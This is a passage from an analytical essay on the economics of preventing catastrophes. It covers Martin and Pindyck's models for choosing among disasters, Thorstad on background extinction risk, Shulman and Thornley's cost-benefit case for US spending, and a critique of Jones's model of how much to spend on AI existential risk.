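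The laws of physics determine whether a collider can make a dangerous strangelet, and no safety budget can change them. The physicists could only learn more about the risk and then decide whether to run the machine, whereas a funder of AI safety can also ask how much another billion dollars would reduce the risk from AI.

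## Martin and Pindyck on choosing among several catastrophes

The studies of climate change and particle colliders each weighed a single danger, but governments face many at once. A league table assumes that governments can judge each danger separately, rank them by benefit-cost ratio and work down the list. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that this method can fail when the catastrophes are large. Even if averting each of five catastrophes is, on its own, worth more than it costs, the best policy may be to avert only three, and not necessarily the three with the highest ratios.

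### A project that passes alone and fails in company

Their simplest example has two catastrophes that will certainly happen at a future date unless society pays to avert them. Each would halve consumption, so the two together would leave a quarter of it. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption now and 35% at the future date. Utility is −1/C (η = 2), as in the example for Weitzman's theorem, and there is no discounting.

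When people face both catastrophes, they would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to avert one of them. Averting either one would cost 35%, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

| Policy | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.33 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

The best policy is to avert one catastrophe and live with the other. Before costs, the first project raises future consumption from a quarter of today's level to a half, which improves utility from −4 to −2. The second raises it from a half to the full amount, which improves utility only from −2 to −1. Once society has averted one catastrophe, people would pay at most 33% to avert the other, which is less than the price.

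### Benefits add, costs multiply

In the full model, disasters are random instead of certain. Consumption normally grows at rate g, and catastrophes of type i strike λᵢ times a year on average. Each strike permanently lowers the logarithm of consumption by a random amount φᵢ, which for small losses is roughly the share of consumption lost. Averting type i requires permanently taxing consumption at rate τᵢ. The benefit, wᵢ, is society's willingness to pay to eliminate that threat while the others remain, also measured as a permanent share of consumption. The symbols δ and η mean the same as in the Ramsey rule, but η now also measures risk aversion.

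An isolated cost-benefit test asks only whether wᵢ is larger than τᵢ. To judge several projects together, Martin and Pindyck convert both figures into utility:

Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1

Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1−η) − 1

When η is above 1, society should choose the set of catastrophes, S, that makes this fraction as large as possible:

(1 + sum of Bᵢ over S) ÷ (product of (1 + Kᵢ) over S)

If society is going to avert catastrophe 1 anyway, catastrophe 2 is worth averting only if B₂/K₂ exceeds 1 + B₁. The benefit-cost ratio required of one project therefore rises with the benefit of another. When η equals 1, this interaction disappears and each project can be evaluated on its own.

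Choosing the best set can require checking every combination, of which there are 128 for seven catastrophes. Working down a list ranked by benefit-cost ratio can fail badly. In one of their examples, converted into shares of consumption with η at 2, averting one catastrophe costs 29% and is worth 89%, while averting another costs 80% and is worth 97%. The ratios are about 3.1 and 1.2. The fraction is 6.4 if society averts only the first or both, and 7.4 if it averts only the second, so the best policy is to skip the project with the higher ratio and fund the other.

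This reversal depends on the projects being all or nothing. Suppose instead that a government can reduce a catastrophe's arrival rate by any proportion, and that each further reduction takes the same share of remaining consumption. The government can then rank projects again, using Bᵢ divided by the logarithm of 1 + Kᵢ. In the example, it should avert the first catastrophe completely and cut the arrival rate of the second by 37%. But the pass mark still depends on everything else the government funds, so nobody can set it by looking at one project.

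Much AI safety work would reduce a risk by degrees, so the second version is more relevant to it. An international agreement that does little until every major country joins is closer to the first.

### Seven catastrophes, without AI

Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven threats, with g and δ both at 2%. They took the figures for floods, storms and earthquakes from records covering 196 countries. Their other figures were much rougher. For nuclear terrorism, they averaged the arrival rates implied by 5% and 50% chances of an attack within ten years. For climate, they doubled an estimate of the cost of complying with the Kyoto Protocol.

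| Catastrophe | Expected events per year | Average loss | Cost (τ) | Worth (w), η = 2 | Worth (w), η = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | Both |
| Climate | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | Only at η = 4 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | Both |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | Only at η = 2 |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | Both |
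| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | Only at η = 2 |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | Neither |

All seven catastrophes pass the isolated test at both levels of risk aversion, but society should avert only five at η = 2 and four at η = 4. Climate is among those to avert only at η = 4 because it is rare and severe, and a more risk-averse society cares more about severe losses.

If these seven catastrophes are ranked by the ordinary ratio, w divided by τ, the best set to avert is the top five at η = 2 and the top four at η = 4. But funding everything with a ratio above 1 would be a mistake. At η = 4, protection against storms is worth about four times its cost and still isn't in the best set.

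The mistake would also have been fairly small. At η = 2, averting the best five is worth as much as a permanent 29% rise in consumption, while averting all seven is worth about 27%. Errors in the guessed probabilities could easily matter more than that difference.

Martin and Pindyck did not include AI among the seven catastrophes, or among the further risks they named and set aside, such as nuclear war, asteroids and nanotechnology. Adding AI would require an arrival rate, a distribution of losses and the cost of prevention, and experts dispute all three. Extinction also doesn't fit the model, because it cannot happen twice and because the expected loss is infinite if consumption falls to zero with η above 1, as in Weitzman's theorem.

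### Counting deaths as well as lost income

The 2015 model measures every harm as lost consumption. To include the virus, Martin and Pindyck had to convert deaths into lost consumption with a rule of thumb, treating the death of 3.5% of the population as a 17.5% fall in consumption. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) includes deaths in the model directly.

Martin and Pindyck start by valuing a statistical life at seven times a person's lifetime consumption. With η at 2, a death is then as bad as an 87.5% fall in that person's consumption. An event that kills 5% of people but leaves the survivors' incomes unchanged is as bad as a 26% fall in consumption for everyone. The model counts everyone missing from the population's normal growth path, including the children the victims would have had. Someone with a person-affecting view would want to leave those children out.

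They then considered pandemics alongside severe economic contractions, with η at 3. If a pandemic with an average death rate of about 4% comes once every 50 years, people would permanently give up about 10% of consumption to remove the threat. If pandemics come twice as often and contractions are also worse, they would give up 18%. Between a third and two-fifths of this willingness to pay exists only because of the contractions, since a pandemic would do more harm to people whom a contraction had already made poorer.

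The 2015 rule also no longer works when deaths are included, because the dead and the survivors don't share one level of consumption. A government instead has to calculate total welfare separately for each combination of policies.

Lowering the assumed value of a life from seven times lifetime consumption to three times cuts the willingness to pay roughly in half. Martin and Pindyck defend their use of the figure by arguing that even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. That argument would not apply to an AI system with, say, a 10% chance of killing everyone.

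### Why extinction reverses the effect

In both models, removing a given danger is more valuable when there are others, because a disaster such as a depression leaves people who badly need protection from the next one. Other extinction risks make removing it less valuable, at least for someone who counts future generations, since extinction would leave nobody to protect.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, showed how large this effect can be. He reworked a published estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that lowers the risk of biological extinction by a hundredth of its level in every century. On one set of assumptions, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved if the total risk of extinction is 1% a century, and $7,100 to $20,000 if it is 20%. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100, so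 whether the programme is more cost-effective than those charities depends on the size of the other extinction risks.

The cost rises 400-fold because the higher risk has two effects. Humanity lasts about a twentieth as long, so the programme can help in a twentieth as many centuries, and each catastrophe it prevents saves a twentieth as many years of future life. A programme that lowered the risk only in the present century would cost about 20 times as much per year of life.

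In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad concludes that pessimism about extinction weakens the case for preventing it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes the related argument that people who acknowledge the risk become more impatient and have less incentive to reduce it.

One reply is that the danger may be temporary. If humanity gets through a few risky decades and is then safe for a very long time, today's high risk only slightly reduces the value of surviving. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that the long-run risk may be far below the 0.1% a year that Stern assumed, which would raise the value of dealing with any single threat. This dispute is hard to settle because nobody can measure the risk of extinction in the year 3000. It matters much less to a funder who counts only people alive today, since they will die within about a century anyway. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background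 Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, also found that small background risks hardly change what people will pay for their own safety.

This reversal creates a different problem for ranking. In the 2015 model, funding one project weakens the case for the next, but funding a project to prevent extinction can strengthen the case for another. Suppose two independent threats each have a 50% chance of ending humanity, so the chance of surviving both is 25%. Removing one threat raises that chance by 25 percentage points, and removing the other as well adds another 50. If each programme costs as much as society would pay for 30 points, neither is worth funding alone. Funding both would gain 75 points for the price of 60, but a society that ranked the programmes by their separate merits would reject both.

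With two threats of 5% each, the interaction is slight, since removing one raises the chance of avoiding both by 4.75 percentage points and then removing the other raises it by 5. The interaction becomes important when individual risks are very high or when moderate ones recur over many centuries.

### When AI changes the other risks

All these calculations treat the catastrophes as independent, but AI could change the odds of several. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AI-enabled cyberattacks could make war more likely. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 experts for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if language models gain several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. In the 2015 model, that would be a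 fivefold increase in the arrival rate of this kind of catastrophe.

AI might also speed up vaccine development or help astronomers find asteroids. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds it unclear in advance whether advanced AI would raise or lower the risk of extinction from other causes, but argues that the risk from AI itself is several orders of magnitude larger than any risk it could remove.

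Martin and Pindyck's 2015 model can handle a policy that affects several threats by treating the portions of risk the policy removes as one catastrophe, whose arrival rate is the sum of their rates. A rule that stops AI models from helping to design viruses should therefore get credit for preventing epidemics as well as for making AI safer. A table with separate rows for "AI" and "pandemics" would either split that credit arbitrarily or count it twice. Shulman and Thornley avoid some of this trouble by costing a package of measures as a whole.

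### National programmes and small grants

Ranking by benefit-cost ratio still works for most philanthropic decisions. When costs and benefits are tiny shares of consumption, the product in the decision rule is almost the same as a sum, so funders can evaluate each project separately. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so a $1 billion grant is less than a thousandth of 1% of it. An agreement to slow AI development that cost several percent of world income would be large enough for the interactions between projects to matter.

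But many modest programmes can add up to a large one. Martin and Pindyck imagine a long list of identical threats, where averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. Every project has a benefit-cost ratio of 1.33, yet society should stop after 17 if η is 2, and after six if η is 4. A foundation is unlikely to reach that point, but a government with a separate programme for every danger might.

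A small funder must still decide what to assume others will do. If governments are about to make nuclear war much less likely, a grant for AI safety may protect a longer future, which raises its benefit-cost ratio even if the grant doesn't change.

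## Shulman and Thornley's budget for preventing catastrophes

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025), Shulman and Thornley applied the rules that American agencies already use for road safety and air pollution. Unlike Martin and Pindyck, they included AI, along with nuclear war and engineered pandemics. They argued that, under those rules, the US government should spend far more than it does on preventing catastrophes, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

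Shulman and Thornley wanted a case for preventing catastrophes that would also persuade a taxpayer who cares only about people alive today. Given their affiliations, one might have expected them to appeal to future generations. When they released the work as a working paper in 2024, Shulman was advising Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety, and Thornley was at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Many people in those circles are longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. Their best-known reason for preventing extinction is that extinction would stop an enormous number of future people from living good lives.

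### From a small cut in risk to $646 billion

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. The world's population should stay below nine billion until 2035, so if one occurred before then and everyone faced the same risk, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect it to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The table shows their cautious calculation next to a more favorable one.

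| | Cautious | Favorable |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the decade's risk | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 181,500 | 917,000 |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Benefit before discounting | $1.27 trillion | $10.8 trillion |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit after ten years' discounting | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 1.6 | 20 |

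In the cautious case, the package costs about $1,200 per American and is worth about $1,960. The $7 million value of a life is the lowest that the Department of Transportation used in 2021, when its main figure was $11.8 million. Both cases assume that the government pays the full cost at the start of the decade and gets the full benefit at the end. They also leave out smaller disasters that the package might prevent.

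The official 7% rate is for effects on investment and the 3% rate is for effects on consumption, as EDGI explains. At the 2% rate in the 2023 guidance, the cautious ratio would be 2.6. Most of the difference between 1.6 and 20 comes from the assumed cut in risk, which multiplies the benefit by five. The higher value of a life multiplies it by 1.7, and the lower discount rate multiplies it by 1.5.

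The usual value of a statistical life is better suited to this calculation than to one about a large risk, because the package lowers each American's chance of dying over ten years by only about 1 in 1,800.

To leave out future generations, Shulman and Thornley count only the benefit to Americans who were already alive in 2025. They estimate that this group would get about 80% of the years of life saved, because a catastrophe in 2035 would mostly kill people born before 2025. That share is worth $517 billion, so the package still passes the cost-benefit test, with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.3.

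The package does less well by a stricter standard from medicine. American researchers often use a threshold of $50,000 per year of healthy life a treatment adds. Shulman and Thornley point out that this figure dates from the 1990s and that adjusting it for inflation and growth would raise it above $100,000. At $100,000 a year, the package is worth about $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, it would fail as a whole, though they believe many of the individual measures would pass.

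### Where the probabilities come from

Shulman and Thornley mostly take their risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord. For the next hundred years, he estimates a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. His AI figure combines a 50% chance that someone builds human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if they do.

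If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them for a century is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of catastrophe. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is 1.85% per decade, since 0.9815¹⁰ is about 0.83. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is then about 1%, which Shulman and Thornley put at roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

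Shulman and Thornley admit that the risk may not be spread evenly. The most dangerous period for AI could be more than a decade away, although people may also be better prepared by then. AI contributes about 1% this decade if the risk is spread evenly, but it would contribute 5% if half of Ord's AI risk fell in this decade.

Ord's figures also measure different things. An existential catastrophe caused by AI might leave billions of people alive but permanently powerless, and preventing that would have no value in a calculation that counts only deaths avoided. Shulman and Thornley assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill at least five billion people, though Shulman expects a less severe famine than in the estimate they cite.

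The $646 billion depends on the 0.1-point cut, which is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement, and not directly on any of these probabilities. To defend the cut, they ask us to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this "a low bar". But the thought experiment only restates the claim, so it gives someone who doubts the 0.1-point cut no new reason to accept it.

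Ord's estimates help us judge how ambitious the claim is. If the risk for the decade is 1.85%, the cautious case requires the package to remove about a twentieth of it, which seems achievable for $400 billion. The favorable case requires it to remove more than a quarter, which is a lot to expect of one government in ten years when much of the nuclear danger depends on decisions by Russia and China. But experts dispute estimates like Ord's, and if the true risk were 0.2%, even the cautious case would require removing half of it.

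### AI's 3% of the money

Nearly all the money in the package would go to preventing pandemics.

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biden administration's 2023 pandemic plan, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion |
| Monitoring of wastewater and waterways for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| Stronger Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
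| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion. The AI money would pay for research on making powerful systems do what people intend, on understanding how neural networks work, and on rules and institutions for governing AI. This $1 billion a year would be at least ten times what they think the world was spending to reduce catastrophic AI risk.

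The whole package has a benefit-cost ratio of at least 1.6 however the cut in risk is divided among its measures, so the ratio doesn't show how AI ranks against nuclear war and pandemics. Suppose the AI and nuclear measures produced nine-tenths of the cut. On the cautious assumptions, their $20 billion would buy benefits of about $580 billion, while the $300 billion for pandemics would buy only $65 billion and fail the cost-benefit test. If AI research instead produced a hundredth of the cut, its $10 billion would buy benefits of $6.5 billion and fail too.

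A break-even analysis gives a better test of the AI share. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, so a benefit of $10 billion requires a cut of about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. On Ord's figures, that is about 1/700 of this decade's AI risk. If the decade's risk were only 1 in 1,000, the research would have to remove about 1.5% of it. If the risk were below 1 in 65,000, no research programme of this size could break even.

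This makes the AI spending look clearly worthwhile to anyone who thinks the danger is near 1%. But the money could do nothing, or could increase the danger if the research helped companies build powerful systems sooner. Shulman and Thornley have no measurements that rule out either outcome.

Shulman and Thornley have much better evidence for the pandemic measures than for the AI spending. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have come about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Preventing a fifth of such pandemics would lower the yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points, which would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures would cost about $30 billion, so they would pay for themselves if they were that effective. This calculation doesn't require a forecast about an unprecedented event. Nobody can check the AI share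 of the budget in the same way, because there is no historical record of comparable AI disasters.

The $10 billion also leaves out what AI rules might cost the economy. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who uses cost-benefit reasoning to oppose regulating AI for existential risk because regulation would hold back a technology with extraordinary benefits. His objection has little force against funding research. But if governance research led to strict limits on AI development, an analyst would have to include the cost of the delay, which could easily exceed $10 billion.

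Critics of precaution often cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, but he is more sympathetic to it when the possible harm is catastrophic. If regulators cannot assign probabilities, he favors a large margin of safety, achieved at the lowest cost, without requiring them to show first that the benefits exceed the costs. This approach avoids the need for an estimate like 0.1 points, but it doesn't determine how large the margin should be, and a funder couldn't use it to compare AI with malaria.

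### Counting only Americans

A catastrophe that killed five billion people would kill fewer than 200 million Americans, so the calculation leaves out about 96% of the deaths. Shulman and Thornley count only Americans because this makes their conclusion harder to reject. If the package is worth its cost for Americans alone, counting everyone else can only strengthen the case.

Counting only national benefits makes a weaker case for the spending in other countries. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, so a British government that paid for the same package would get about a fifth of the benefit. Its benefit-cost ratio would be around 0.3, or lower using the smaller value that British officials put on a life. Every country except the largest and richest could reasonably refuse to pay, even though all of them would gain if someone did.

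Shulman and Thornley propose that countries share the cost. They imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On the cautious assumptions, it is too expensive for the United States alone, but a coalition could split the cost so that every member gains more than it pays. This is right in principle, though each country would still prefer the others to pay. The case for AI safety in small countries would also then depend on a treaty that may never exist.

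US agencies have sometimes counted harm to people abroad, as the Biden administration did when it estimated the social cost of carbon. The 2023 White House guidance, since withdrawn, explained when agencies could consider global effects, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*.

Counting only benefits to a country's own citizens is a serious problem for a global ranking. Malaria kills hardly any Americans, so a US government following this rule would assign almost no value to a mosquito net in Nigeria. It would still value AI safety, because an AI catastrophe would kill Americans too. AI safety would therefore rank above malaria prevention no matter how cheap the nets were.

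Counting everyone can raise or lower the package's benefit-cost ratio, depending on the value assigned to a life. The cautious version of the package saves five million expected lives worldwide. At $7 million per life, its ratio rises from 1.6 to about 44. At about $190,000, the value implied by Lomborg's figures for the Copenhagen Consensus policies, it falls to 1.2. To match those policies' average ratio of about 50 at that lower value, the $10 billion for AI would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 1,000. That is a tenth of the AI risk that Ord's figures imply for this decade, and much harder to achieve than a reduction of 1 in 65,000.

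### Why they leave future generations out

A government that valued ten trillion future lives at $7 million each, without discounting, would value a one-in-a-billion reduction in extinction risk at $70 billion. Paying for every project said to achieve this could take most of the money people now spend on themselves.

Shulman and Thornley write that such a government might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky research, or build underground colonies where residents would stay permanently and train to restart civilisation. To afford this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. They call these policies "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt and maintain them. Standard cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety.

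The argument works against giving future people unlimited weight, but few governments are likely to try that. A legislature could care about future people and still limit how much it asks present people to sacrifice, just as it can fund foreign aid without giving away most of its budget. Schmidt and Barrett's *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2023) takes nearly the opposite view to Shulman and Thornley. It explores the case for giving significant weight to very long-term effects when judging institutions, and suggests that the standard argument for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

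Shulman and Thornley still count future people indirectly, through what citizens today would pay to help them. Eric Posner and Sunstein have argued that agencies should count citizens' willingness to pay for things that mainly help others. The Justice Department has already done so for wheelchair access, considering what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible. If Americans would each pay $5 a year for the long-term future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges that help survivors of a catastrophe rebuild.

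Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should try to persuade voters to pay more to protect future people, but should not press governments to spend more than voters are willing to pay. This respects voters, but it makes the weight given to future people depend entirely on how much present people care about them. We admire some politicians for acting against injustice before most voters were willing to make the sacrifices required. A movement that demands too much may lose its influence, which is a practical reason for restraint, but that doesn't show that going further would be wrong.

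### How much is lost by ignoring the future

Shulman and Thornley argue that their policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. The best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, they say, and each further measure reduces the risk by less. In their invented example, an engineered virus has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories halve the first probability and better monitoring halves the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point.

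These two measures act on the same threat, so each leaves less risk for the other to reduce. Much AI safety work is probably similar, since better training and better monitoring are both ways to prevent the same failure. Measures against separate extinction threats, by contrast, can make each other more valuable.

The claim is less convincing for AI than for pandemics. A government that cared greatly about future people might slow AI development for years, which could reduce the risk much more than $10 billion of research would. Shulman and Thornley mention very cautious regulation as one of the burdens of a longtermist policy, because people would miss out on new medicines and other products. If slowing down is the most effective protection against AI, a policy that rules it out as too burdensome could leave much of the risk in place.

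Leaving out the future also changes the ranking. By Ord's estimates, AI is twice as likely as nuclear war to cause a global catastrophe this century, but a hundred times as likely to cause an existential one, because he expects humanity to recover from most nuclear wars. A government that counts only present lives has good reason to spend on both, while one that gives great weight to future generations would move money from preventing nuclear war to AI safety. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge this, but they expect the shift to make little difference once the best AI measures have funding.

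The argument may give longtermists little reason to change their plans. Oxford University Press published the chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). A review of the book, *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find*, found surprisingly few new ideas that should change what longtermist organisations do, and listed Shulman and Thornley's chapter without comment. The chapter mainly advises on what to ask of governments, and a foundation choosing between AI safety and malaria prevention would still need to know which does more good per dollar.

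## Jones's estimate of how much to spend on AI risk

Shulman and Thornley asked whether a particular package of measures was worth its cost. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asked how much of its income a country should spend to make AI less likely to kill everyone. He concluded that in most of the scenarios he tried, the United States could justify spending at least 1% of GDP (more than $310 billion) a year, even counting only the benefits to people already alive. His model is short enough to check by hand. Its results depend heavily on how much spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured, and it also seems to contain a units error that makes the published budgets too high.

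### Three numbers multiplied together

Jones imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and AI safety. At the end of a period of several years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. The person should keep adding to the safety budget until the last dollar does only as much good there as it would have done as consumption. Economists call this a first-order condition, and Jones rearranges it into

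s ÷ (1 − s) = E × p × V

- s is the share of income that goes to safety, so the left side is safety spending relative to consumption.
- E is the effectiveness of spending, or the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
- p is the risk of extinction.
- V is the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption.

Jones chose numbers he considered low to get a rough answer. He set E at 0.01, so that 1% more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. He set p at 1%. For V, he divided the usual $10 million value of a statistical life by average yearly consumption of $56,000, which gives about 180. The product, 0.01 × 1% × 180, is 1.8%, so the person should spend a little under 1.8% of income on safety.

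Official guidance supports the figure Jones used for the value of a life, and surveys of AI researchers give some basis for the risk. Jones offered no data for the effectiveness of spending and wrote only that 0.01 seemed plausible. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put two question marks over this number in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He still praised Jones for tackling an important problem despite the lack of data.

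### The baseline answer of 15.8%

For a fuller answer, Jones had to assume how the risk falls as spending rises. His formula is equivalent to

p(s) = p₀ × [1 − f + f × (1 − a)^(Ts)]

Here p₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, f is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, a is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove, and T is the number of years until the danger arrives. In the baseline, p₀ is 1%, f and a are both one half, and T is 10. Spending one year's GDP would therefore cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would cut it to 0.625%.

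Jones set η, from the Ramsey rule, at 2. He also lowered V from 180 to about 120, because he discounts the future by 1% a year and a typical 40-year-old will have fewer years left when the danger arrives. With these values, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which removes two-thirds of the removable risk.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year | Risk left |
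|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
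| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Halving the risk has the same effect on the budget as halving the value of a life, because the model multiplies the two. The budget can fall if safety research is more effective, because a smaller sum achieves most of the possible reduction in risk, or if it is less effective, because the money reduces the risk too little. In the last row, Jones adds one future generation as large as the present one and values each of its lives at twice that of a 40-year-old, which triples V.

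### When the best budget is zero

The first dollar is the most productive in this model, because each later one acts on a smaller remaining risk. If even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of survival, the person should spend nothing. This happens, approximately, when

a × T × W < 1

where W = f × p₀ × V is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, in years of income. In the baseline W is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6, and the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If money could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, the left side would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. An initial risk of 0.1% instead of 1% would have the same result. A danger can thus deserve no money either because it is very unlikely or because money does little about it.

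Jones then ran the model 10 million times with random inputs. He drew the initial risk from 0 to 2%, the removable part from 0 to 100%, the effect of a year's GDP from 0 to 99%, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. Within each range, every value was equally likely. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he raised the upper limit on the initial risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 13%.

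The 8.1% comes from runs in which the planner knows the true risk and how effective the spending is, and chooses a budget to match. A real government has to choose one budget before it knows either, weighing the cases where the money works against those where it is wasted. Its best budget could be higher or lower than 8.1%, and need not be zero even though a third of the runs give a budget of zero.

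Treating all values within each range as equally likely also makes very small values rare. Only 5% of Jones's draws for the risk are below 0.1%. Someone who doesn't even know the order of magnitude might instead give equal probability to each tenfold step between 1 in a million and 2%. Half the draws would then be below about 1 in 7,000, and the average risk would fall from 1% to 0.2%.

### Ten years of protection for the price of one

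The baseline looks wrong when we work out what one person pays. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year on safety for ten years costs about $134,000 and lowers the person's risk of dying by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, a quarter of the cost. Jones suggests in the introduction that removing an entire 1% risk might be worth 5 to 10% of income a year, yet in the baseline people spend 15.8% a year to remove a third of that risk.

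The ten-year period seems to be the cause. The formula for the risk includes the effect of ten years of spending, but the first-order condition includes the cost of only one. If we include the cost of all ten, T drops out of the condition for zero spending, which becomes a × W < 1. In the baseline, a × W is 0.3, so the best budget is zero. This is easier to see in Jones's August 2025 slides, where spending a year's GDP in the baseline cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That cut is worth $25,000 per person but costs $85,000.

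The correction still allows large budgets. The right amount to spend depends on the risk multiplied by the value of life, so overvaluing survival tenfold has the same effect as overstating the risk tenfold. Jones's 15.8% of GDP is therefore the right amount for a risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. With his other baseline assumptions, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The model supports spending a large share of GDP at those levels of risk, but not at Jones's more cautious 1%.

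The simulation results also change a lot. By a rough calculation, the best budget would be zero in more than four-fifths of the main runs and in about half of the runs that allow a risk of up to 10%. The rough case shrinks from 1.8% of GDP to about 0.18% a year for ten years, or about $56 billion a year. It stays above zero because it assumes that every 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by a fixed percentage, which makes the first few billion dollars very productive.

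In the abstract of his published chapter, Jones still recommends spending at least 1% of GDP on AI risk in most cases, and he gave Gilson the same figure in January 2026.

### What would the money buy?

At the best budget in Jones's baseline, spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.275%. That makes spending 27 times as effective as in his rough case, and he had no measurements to help him choose between the two.

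It is also unclear whether AI safety could use so much money. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, cites estimates that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020 and that about 400 people worked on aligning AI in 2022. Both numbers have grown since, but even at $1 million per researcher, $310 billion a year would pay for 310,000 researchers. In Jones's formula, the hundredth billion dollars removes almost as much risk as the first, and there is no delay for training people or finding projects. In practice, much of a sudden increase might go to higher salaries. At the end of the slides, Jones suggests that a smaller figure, $100 billion, is easy to justify.

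Funders could spend money faster on computing power than on hiring, especially now that AI systems do some of the research themselves. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that starts with 50% of its computing power in research on more capable AI, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Moving some of the customers' share to safety, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. While the AI is being developed, customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received. Gan specifies where the resources come from more precisely than Jones's formula does, but describes the results as a scenario built from judgements about risk, so the effectiveness of safety work is still a guess.

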